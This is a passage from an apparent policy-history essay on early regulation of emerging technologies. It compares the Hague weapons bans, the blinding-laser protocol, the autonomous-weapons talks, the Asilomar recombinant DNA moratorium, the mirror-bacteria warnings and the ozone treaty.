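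Germany used both loopholes. In October 1914, at Neuve-Chapelle in France, its artillery fired about 3,000 shells that contained an irritant powder packed around shrapnel balls. Because the shrapnel could wound people, spreading the irritant was not the shells' only purpose. The irritant was so weak that the troops under fire hardly noticed it. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened almost 6,000 steel cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into trenches held by French and Algerian troops. Estimates of the dead range from under a thousand to about 5,000. German officials argued that a cylinder is not a projectile, and that France had already used tear gas.

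Better wording would probably not have prevented the attack. The Hague rules on land warfare already banned poison without mentioning shells, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* describes the gas declaration as an application of that older rule. By 1916 both sides were also firing shells whose only real purpose was to spread lethal gas, which they had promised not to do. The loophole gave Germany an excuse for the first attack. After that, each side was more afraid of falling behind than of breaking the law, and British troops released chlorine within about five months. *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons*, an online history, concludes that the two Hague conferences had little effect on warfare in the early twentieth century.

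Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however an army delivered them. Italy still used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. The main armies in Europe did not use it on the battlefield in the Second World War. By then they knew what gas did, and each side expected the other to retaliate in kind, so the protocol only partly explains their restraint.

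### The protocol on blinding lasers

By the 1980s, armies routinely used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A beam far too weak to burn skin can destroy the retina, because the eye's lens focuses the light on a tiny spot. Doctors could do very little to repair the damage. Goggles offered limited protection because they block only certain wavelengths.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem of blinding laser weapons at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then brought together eye specialists, psychologists, laser engineers, military officers and lawyers at four meetings between 1989 and 1991. It published their findings in 1993. The campaign concentrated on blindness and described what it would mean for large numbers of young soldiers to come home permanently blind. It also warned that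 portable lasers would be cheap enough for terrorists and criminals to obtain.

Some governments were not convinced that blinding weapons should be banned. American officials had argued that blinding a soldier was no worse than killing one, and worried that a ban would expose troops to legal challenge whenever a rangefinder injured someone's eyes.

Blinding lasers were closer to use in 1995 than gas shells had been in 1899. Norinco, a Chinese state company, was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, which it said could injure eyes at two to three kilometres. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was intended for use against enemy sights but could also have blinded the person looking through them. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, published details of this and other American programmes that May. In September the Pentagon announced a policy against lasers designed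 to blind people permanently, and in October it cancelled the rifle-mounted system.

On 13 October 1995, delegates in Vienna adopted the ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. The new protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. The parties promised not to use or transfer laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The second half of that phrase closed the kind of gap that Germany had exploited with its shrapnel shells. The drafters also defined permanent blindness by a standard eye-test score, so a government could not easily dispute what counted.

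The protocol allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and it does not prohibit blinding people as a side effect of legitimate uses, including attacks on optical equipment. It also does not ban developing or owning blinding lasers, and it has no inspectors.

More than a hundred countries have joined the protocol, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States. There is no confirmed case of an army using a weapon designed to blind people in battle. In 2003, however, North Korean troops reportedly aimed a ZM-87 at two American helicopters, and in 2018 the United States complained that lasers from near a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two of its airmen. The protocol permits dazzlers and more powerful lasers that shoot down drones, and armies have bought both.

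### Why one ban held

| | Balloons | Gas shells | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value at the time | Slight, but about to rise quickly | Unknown | Modest |
| Substitutes | None beyond the range of artillery | Few against men in trenches | Guns, dazzlers and lasers aimed at equipment |
| Wording | Broad enough to cover new kinds of aircraft | Only shells, and only those with one purpose | One injury, whatever else the weapon does |
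| Public revulsion | Limited | Strong, but mostly after Ypres | Stirred up in advance by campaigners |
| Duration | Five years, then until a conference that never met | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Means of revision | Renewal at the next conference | None built in | Regular review conferences |

Precise wording helps, but it cannot explain the pattern alone. The balloon declaration had broader wording than the gas declaration and failed sooner. Its short duration mattered because a government could let it lapse without publicly breaking a promise. But a permanent ban might not have lasted much longer, since a party could have left with a year's notice.

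The laser case doesn't test review conferences, because governments have never amended the protocol. The role of revulsion is harder to judge. The ICRC created revulsion against lasers before there were many victims, which nobody had done for gas, but the campaign also asked for less.

The explanation that best fits the record is that states accept bans on weapons that have little military value or that other weapons can replace. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia accepted a ban on bombing from balloons when balloons were of little use as bombers, and rejected almost the same ban eight years later, when aircraft had improved. Armies that gave up blinding lasers could still shoot enemy soldiers, dazzle them or destroy their optical sights.

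This supports the common objection that pre-emptive bans succeed only where states did not want the weapon. If that were always true, such bans would not count as steering.

The laser case does not quite fit the objection. China had a laser weapon on the market, and the US Army was about to buy its own. Both governments had wanted the weapon enough to pay for its development, and the US cancelled its programme within weeks of the protocol. The Pentagon might have dropped the programme anyway, but the timing, after months of public criticism, makes it likely that the campaign had some effect.

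A third declaration from 1899 banned bullets that expand in the body. Britain had already used these bullets in colonial wars and defended them at the conference, but it joined the declaration in 1907. Armies have mostly kept to the rule in wars between states. Again, they had a good substitute in the ordinary bullet.

A more defensible version of the objection is that governments will give up weapons they only slightly want, but rarely ones they think they need. They can also change their minds about what they need after signing a treaty. More than 160 countries, many of which had used or stockpiled anti-personnel landmines, joined the 1997 treaty banning them. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared a Russian invasion.

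An early ban can stop a small programme before the army, the manufacturer and their supporters in the legislature have much to lose, which is Collingridge's point about entrenchment. But if governments sign early because they do not yet know what the weapon can do, their agreement is worth less than it seems. In 1995 the lasers already worked, and the negotiators had a fairly good idea of what they were giving up.

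### Autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at CCW meetings since 2014. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the usual UN description of these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Software selects the target, even if a person decides to launch the weapon.

Supporters of a treaty have plenty of votes in the UN General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that, by the campaign's count, 163 states supported a resolution in autumn 2026. But such resolutions are not binding, and the CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision there. In September 2026, the 128 countries in the CCW talks agreed on a text defining the weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)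 reported that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed one, and by the campaign's count 98 countries supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was enough. JURIST reported that delegates instead gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

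The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC regretted the result. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

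The laser protocol took nine years from the Red Cross conference to adoption and almost three more to come into force. If delegates adopted a binding protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and countries ratified it at the same pace, it would come into force in the second half of 2031, about seventeen years after the talks began.

On a literal reading of the UN description, some of these weapons are older than the talks. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without an operator's approval. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, but it did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone that way.

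How common autonomous weapons are now depends on what people count as autonomous. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes a growing deployment of them, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. But many military drones still have a human pilot who picks the target, including some Ukrainian models in which software steers the last few hundred metres. ABC News cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. It is therefore too late for a treaty to precede the first use of these weapons, but one could still come before they are widely used.

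The comparison with the earlier bans is mostly discouraging. Autonomy has great military value, and in Ukraine the best substitute, a human pilot, often fails because the enemy jams the radio link. A blinding laser is a distinct device built to cause a particular injury, whereas autonomy can be added to an existing drone with a software update. An inspector could not tell from the outside whether a drone had been updated, and few armies would let a foreigner read their weapons' code.

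The ICRC has proposed a narrower rule that would be closer to the laser protocol. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the rest. Armies could use autonomy against missiles, radars and perhaps tanks, where they value it highly and fewer people object. The rule would still be harder to keep than the laser ban, because software that recognises a truck can be retrained to recognise a soldier.

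Supporters could also leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. No single country could then block the text. But the United States, Russia, India and Israel would probably stay out, as most of the great powers stayed out of the balloon ban in 1907. In Geo News' report, the campaign funder Lex International names all four among the main opponents. The landmine treaty still influenced some countries that never joined, and legal exports of the mines almost stopped for about two decades. That kind of pressure would be weaker against drones, because farmers, film crews and hobbyists can also buy much of the hardware.

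## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: research paused by scientists

Governments took years to negotiate the weapons bans. In July 1974, by contrast, eleven American scientists asked biologists around the world to stop certain experiments at once, and everyone did. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. After a conference, the main American funder of medical research attached safety rules to its grants. In 2024 another group of scientists asked that nobody make mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms they thought were at least ten years away.

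### Berg's experiment and the moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, would copy the combined molecule. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course that June, one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object that the bacterium might carry cancer genes into people's intestines. Berg consulted colleagues and decided that autumn to postpone the *E. coli* part of the experiment, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

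At the time, few laboratories could join DNA. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague discovered that a newly isolated enzyme made it easy, and Berg later compared the new method to a high-school experiment. Herbert Boyer used the enzyme to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics, and in June 1973 he described the work at a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting. Two scientists there asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants voted to send the US National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the problem. A smaller majority voted to publish the letter.

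The Academy asked Berg to lead the study. His committee met for a day in April 1974 and published its conclusions in July. It asked scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, when no such strain already existed
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

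Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that scientists everywhere observed it, including some who disagreed with it. It lasted about seven months, but it began a year after the Gordon Conference. During that year, researchers put toad genes into *E. coli* and prepared to add fruit fly genes.

### The Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists had to decide whether to end the moratorium and, if so, what precautions to take.

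The scientists disagreed sharply. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without strict rules. Some participants complained that the draft rules would confine harmless work to a few expensive laboratories. Others pointed out that nobody knew which work was harmless, and that the pause had stopped the experiments most likely to find out.

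On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how courts might hold scientists and universities liable if an experiment hurt somebody, and said the secretary of labor might have the final say over safety rules. His talk frightened the audience. That night the organisers wrote a statement, which the scientists approved in the morning with four or five votes against, including Watson's. Under the statement, most research could resume with safeguards that matched the estimated risk, but a few experiments would have to wait. An NIH committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

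### The containment levels

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976 that relied on two kinds of barrier. One was physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory. The guidelines divided it into four levels.

| Level | What the laboratory had to do |
|---|---|
| P1 | Follow ordinary good practice at an open bench, such as disinfecting surfaces |
| P2 | Keep visitors out during experiments and use ventilated cabinets for steps that create a spray |
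| P3 | Control entry, keep air flowing into the room and use safety cabinets routinely |
| P4 | Work through gloves in sealed cabinets, inside an isolated unit with airlocks, showers and treated waste |

Biological containment means using bacteria that are too weak to survive if they escape. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, championed the idea at Asilomar. Under the middle of three grades of containment, no more than one cell in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. But ten millilitres of a dense culture can hold 10 billion cells, so a spill of that size could leave about 100 survivors.

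The NIH therefore combined the two barriers, and a researcher could make up for less of one with more of the other. A researcher inserting random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria could use middle-grade bacteria in a P4 laboratory. A P3 laboratory was enough for top-grade bacteria, whose weakness in animals other researchers had confirmed. The approach outlasted the original rules. ORF Middle East, a think tank, traces the biosafety levels laboratories now use worldwide partly to Asilomar.

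In 1977 specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut infection. The NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by 2015 those rules placed few limits on ordinary recombinant DNA research. This is the kind of correction Collingridge wanted, because the rules were strict while scientists knew little about the risks, and the NIH could loosen them without asking Congress.

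### Whether the danger was real

The hazards discussed at Asilomar turned out to be close to non-existent. MIRI, which published Grace's study, notes that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. Some had good reasons to doubt the danger at the time. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that a bacterium with foreign genes would compete poorly with natural ones, and researchers already knew that most laboratory mutants are feeble. But they did not yet know that bacteria routinely take up foreign DNA in nature. Grace tentatively sides with the majority who thought the risk was worth acting on. She also points out that a person can sensibly support precautions against a disaster they think is unlikely.

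Grace considers the danger only partly new. The organisms had no known equivalent, and scientists could not assume they would be as harmless as most natural bacteria. But a new infection would still have spread like other infections, and doctors would have responded with familiar measures such as quarantine.

The danger discussed at Asilomar was also near-term. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled spending little time on anything more than five years away. He knew of nobody who had predicted that joining DNA would become so easy. Partly for this reason, AI Impacts, in its survey of early action, scored Asilomar well below Szilard's efforts.

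The scientists therefore had almost no lead time when the Gordon Conference met, and they gained some by pausing the riskiest experiments. The first NIH rules came 20 months after that meeting, and the moratorium covered the last seven of those months. Szilard had tried something similar with nuclear physics in 1939, but he asked physicists only to stop publishing, and the effort failed because one laboratory in Paris refused.

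It is hard to tell how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the chance. The procedures would prevent half the harm if the organisms caused a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay its destruction by about a month. She also found that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed.

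The clearest benefit was to ordinary laboratory safety. In the early 1970s many molecular biologists had trained as chemists or physicists and knew little about handling germs. They worked with viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug between the culture and their lips. Under the new rules, they had to learn safer habits. But the moratorium also delayed useful research, and Baltimore thought the attention to recombinant DNA had probably distracted people from natural germs, which he considered more promising as weapons.

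Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause their own research for several months, but because there was no disaster to prevent, it is very weak evidence that such pauses prevent disasters.

### Why scientists complied

The field was small, and the people who asked for the pause were among its leaders. Anyone who ignored them would have had to present the results to colleagues who had given up similar work. Berg had already responded to this kind of pressure in 1971, when a phone call from a younger scientist made him reconsider.

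The NIH then made compliance with the guidelines a condition of its grants, so it could control nearly every American university laboratory without a new law. The condition did not apply to companies, but Grace found that they followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. They had strong incentives to avoid trouble and more money to spend on safety.

Many scientists also feared that if they didn't write the rules, politicians would. This fear was reasonable, and Asilomar only partly removed the threat. Members of Congress drafted bills to regulate the research, opponents asked courts to forbid it, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned some of it, then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during most of the dispute, describes about five years of recriminations. But Congress never passed a law. Berg thought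 it lost interest partly because recombinant DNA had begun to look profitable.

Early on, few companies had a stake in the outcome. *The Biorisk Question*, from the biotechnology company Asimov, estimates that Boyer and Stanley Cohen's patent on the technique earned $250 million over its lifetime. In 2001 Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well again. The scientists had reached agreement in 1975 before an "entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition" could form, but newer disputes involved more money and deeper moral disagreements. The lawyer Hank Greely, in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, thought there had been too few similar attempts to judge the method at all.

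### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from discussion. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the public should take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

The meeting lacked some relevant expertise even in science. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal epidemics, asked the panel on bacteria which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted to very little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, noticed that there were no ecologists with a global point of view. The scientists were also judging their own work. Pollack described a "shade" that comes over people's eyes when a hazard involves their own experiments,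 and Berg, Watson and Singer had all noticed colleagues who worried about every experiment except the ones they wanted to do.

*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that the Asilomar conference's main legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. In Hurlbut's view, self-governance protects scientists' autonomy for a while but makes the public distrust them in the long run. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes Susan Wright, a historian of science, who called it a myth that scientists under competitive pressure can judge their own work dispassionately. She also thought the NIH had dismantled the controls without knowing enough about the hazards.

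Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. The participants could not have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering in four days, and they had no control over armies. One working group did urge governments to ban military uses by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention had already opened for signature in 1972, and it came into force a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union joined it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme and engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, work much like the experiments civilian scientists had just agreed to postpone.

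That history supports the critics' view that weapons were the more serious danger, but it also supports Berg's view that a conference of biologists could not have done much about them. The criticism of who made the decisions is harder to answer. The organisers could have invited more public health experts and ecologists without losing control of the agenda, and people who lived near the laboratories had an obvious interest in the result. In the scientists' favour, they had raised the alarm themselves, though doing so held back some of their own research, and they let reporters watch.

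### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, and some may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and evolution could not produce one because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

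Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or attack a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., *Science*) that they could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They added that even a less adaptable mirror bacterium might do irreversible harm.

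They included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter and the geneticists Craig Venter and George Church, along with immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists. The group was much broader than the one at Asilomar. Some of its members had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how enthusiasm for mirror bacteria faded once synthetic biologists discussed them with people from other fields.

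Adamala and colleagues judged that the ability to make mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would require large investments. GESDA, a Geneva foundation, reports in *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) that most experts expect it to take one to three decades. If they are right, the warning is close to the kind of prescient action that AI Impacts looked for.

The 38 scientists made several requests:

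- Nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, even weakened ones, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.
- Funders should state that they will not support such work.
- Governments and scientists should consider limits on a few of the technologies that would make it possible.
- Research on individual mirror molecules should continue without new restrictions.

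This is stricter than Asilomar, where scientists accepted most experiments if the containment was good enough. Grace's example of the monthly escape shows why. Containment is reasonable when people can recover from the danger, but if a single escape could be permanent, containment mainly delays the harm. Adamala and colleagues add that once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, other people could make one without the safeguards, and they do not expect medicines to solve the problem. WHO agrees in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that doctors would have few treatments and that protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible.

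A ban on mirror bacteria would also give up much less than a permanent moratorium on recombinant DNA would have, since recombinant DNA has given doctors a plentiful supply of insulin and many other drugs. The WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity. Mirror bacteria could in theory make mirror drugs, but chemists may be able to make enough without them.

### What institutions had done by late 2026

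Scientists responded quickly, and in February 2025 a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Nearly 100 experts signed it, according to ECOticias, a Spanish environmental news site. Conferences followed in Paris, Manchester and Washington. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes one workshop that included sessions on past scientific controversies and on how to involve the public, something Asilomar had largely neglected to do.

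International bodies took up the issue within about a year. UNESCO's bioethics committee, which can only advise governments, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The WHO published its assessment in February 2026. In March, according to BBC Science Focus, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

Funders and governments have been slower to set binding limits. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady said he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026.

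The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits making mirror bacteria as a weapon, but it allows biological research for peaceful purposes and has no inspectors. A scientist who made mirror bacteria out of curiosity would probably not violate it.

### Disagreement about the risk and the limits

The US National Academies held a two-day workshop in September 2025, at the request of a non-profit organisation that several of the 38 scientists advise. The organisers did not seek a consensus, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a wide range of opinion. Some participants said there was too little evidence to judge the threat. Nobody knows how well a mirror bacterium would compete with natural ones for food, or how quickly an immune system might learn to respond to it. One member of the planning committee thought that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a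 self-replicating mirror organism, and another thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

Much of the dispute is about how early to stop. Some scientists would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could be useful for making drugs, but it might also bring researchers too close to creating a living mirror cell. At the workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be a red line, while another participant said that major technical obstacles might still separate a mirror ribosome from a living organism. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist who makes mirror-image proteins and DNA, defended research on mirror molecules in a commentary for *Nature* that month. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post, lists the commentary alongside a news report on the growing argument over restrictions.

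Sceptics can also point to Asilomar, where many of the world's best biologists worried about a danger that barely existed. The warning about mirror bacteria could turn out the same way. Researchers can safely test some of its claims, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, and Adamala and colleagues recommend such studies. But nobody could observe how a whole mirror bacterium behaves in soil or the sea without making one and releasing it.

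The case against making mirror bacteria is strong even if the probability of disaster is small, because society would lose so little by going without them. The case for banning earlier steps, such as making mirror ribosomes, is weaker because a ban could prevent the development of new medicines. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how hard it would be to get from mirror ribosomes to mirror bacteria, and experts disagree about that.

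### Keeping a pause in place for decades

The pause on recombinant DNA had to last for seven months. A pause on mirror bacteria might have to last indefinitely, while the work becomes easier and more laboratories become able to do it. As an invented example, suppose that 20 laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and that each, deciding independently, has a 99.5 per cent chance of complying in any one year. The chance that all of them comply is about 90 per cent over one year but only 13 per cent over twenty, which shows why voluntary agreement becomes less reliable with time.

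Withholding funding is also less effective than it was in 1975. The NIH dominated the funding of molecular biology then, but mirror biology has supporters in several countries, and a private donor or a military programme could ignore what public funders decide. If creating a mirror bacterium would take large investments, public funders could still block most of the likely routes by refusing to fund the work, and refusing is easiest now, before researchers have built careers on it.

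Carnegie Endowment (2025), reporting on discussions with scientists, companies and international organisations, recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which it expects to prepare the way for stronger government action. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* puts diplomacy first and urges the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China. It rejects secrecy because the materials and skills are already spread around the world, and warns that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

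The 38 scientists wanted to ensure that making a mirror bacterium would still require several difficult and expensive steps. They suggested monitoring purchases of some specialised materials and reviewing the controls regularly as science advances. Suppliers and governments could then notice an attempt before it succeeded. The scientists at Asilomar never had to arrange such monitoring because they were asking only their own colleagues to wait.

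## The ozone layer: a treaty based on a prediction

In 1974 two chemists raised the alarm about a family of gases that, unlike mirror bacteria, already existed. People around the world were using them in refrigerators and hairsprays, and nobody had yet detected any harm. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the gases, and in 1990 they agreed to end it.

### What Molina and Rowland predicted

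Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In the 1930s, firms adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, as refrigerants because earlier refrigerants were flammable or toxic. CFCs also worked well in spray cans, and by 1968 annual sales of CFC aerosols had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

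CFCs are safe to handle because they react with almost nothing. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what eventually happened to them. They published an answer in *Nature* in June 1974:

1. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air and nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift slowly up to the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms.
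3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
4. The new molecule meets a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which can then attack more ozone.

Because the chlorine survives each cycle, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland estimated that a CFC molecule lasts 40 to 150 years. In 1974 the atmosphere contained only about five years' worth of production. If firms kept releasing the same amount every year, the gas would accumulate until the yearly loss matched the yearly release. With a lifetime of 100 years, that would happen when the air held 100 years' worth, or 20 times the 1974 level. They also warned that any damage would keep growing for some time after people noticed it, because gas already released would still be rising.

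The prediction came from calculations and laboratory measurements. The British scientist James Lovelock had detected CFCs in the lower atmosphere, but he thought they posed no conceivable hazard. Rowland and Molina soon estimated that the world would eventually lose 7 to 13 per cent of its ozone if releases continued at about a million tonnes a year. Ozone levels vary so much naturally that the early stages of such a loss would have been very hard to detect.

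### The aerosol ban and the industry's resistance

Many American shoppers stopped buying aerosols before their government acted, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its products. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in most spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. Aerosols accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants, pumps and roll-on sticks. The bans were anticipatory, since nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

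Other uses were harder to restrict. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but insisted that no such evidence existed. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the remaining uses. Producers and their customers formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and the agency shelved the plan under President Ronald Reagan. DuPont then cut back its search for substitutes, because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs remained legal.

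The forecasts also kept changing. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss was about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. A company could reasonably argue for waiting until the science improved. World CFC production had dipped after the aerosol bans but was growing again by the mid-1980s.

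International talks began in 1982 under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries asked everyone to ban aerosols, as most of them had done. The European Community preferred its own policy, a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its firms little because they had plenty of unused capacity. The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research but required no cuts. Delegates agreed to keep negotiating and to aim for a binding protocol by 1987.

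### The hole that the models missed

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from the Halley research station in Antarctica. If compressed to ground-level pressure, the ozone above Halley in October would have formed a layer about 3 millimetres thick in the early 1970s and about 2 millimetres thick by 1984.

Researchers had expected a slow, slight thinning over the whole planet, mostly at an altitude of around 40 kilometres. They found a severe loss much lower, over Antarctica in the southern spring. NASA's satellites had also recorded the loss, but the processing software flagged such low values as probable errors, and scientists were still checking them.

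The models failed because they included only reactions between gases. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is bound in compounds that do not attack ozone. During the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds traps air cold enough for clouds to form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split when it returns in spring. Molina and Rowland had pointed out in 1974 that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles.

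Molina and Rowland were right about the chemicals responsible, the role of chlorine and the long delay between emissions and damage, but the forecasts built on their work were wrong about where the damage would appear and how fast. In 1984, several years after the hole had begun to form, an official relying on the best available estimate would have concluded that the danger was small.

Even so, the theory immediately gave Farman's team a possible explanation. Other scientists proposed changes in air circulation or in the sun's activity, and it took two Antarctic expeditions to settle the matter. In August and September 1987, researchers sent aircraft into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in Molina and Rowland's equations, rose. They announced the result on 30 September, two weeks after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

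### How far the forecast explains the treaty

The protocol required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce it. It also froze consumption of halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The parties had tightened the CFC schedule twice by the end of 1992.

| Cut in CFCs from the 1986 level | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
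|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | mid-1993 | – | – |
| 50 per cent | mid-1998 | 1995 | – |
| 75 per cent | – | – | 1994 |
| 85 per cent | – | 1997 | – |
| 100 per cent | – | 2000 | 1996 |

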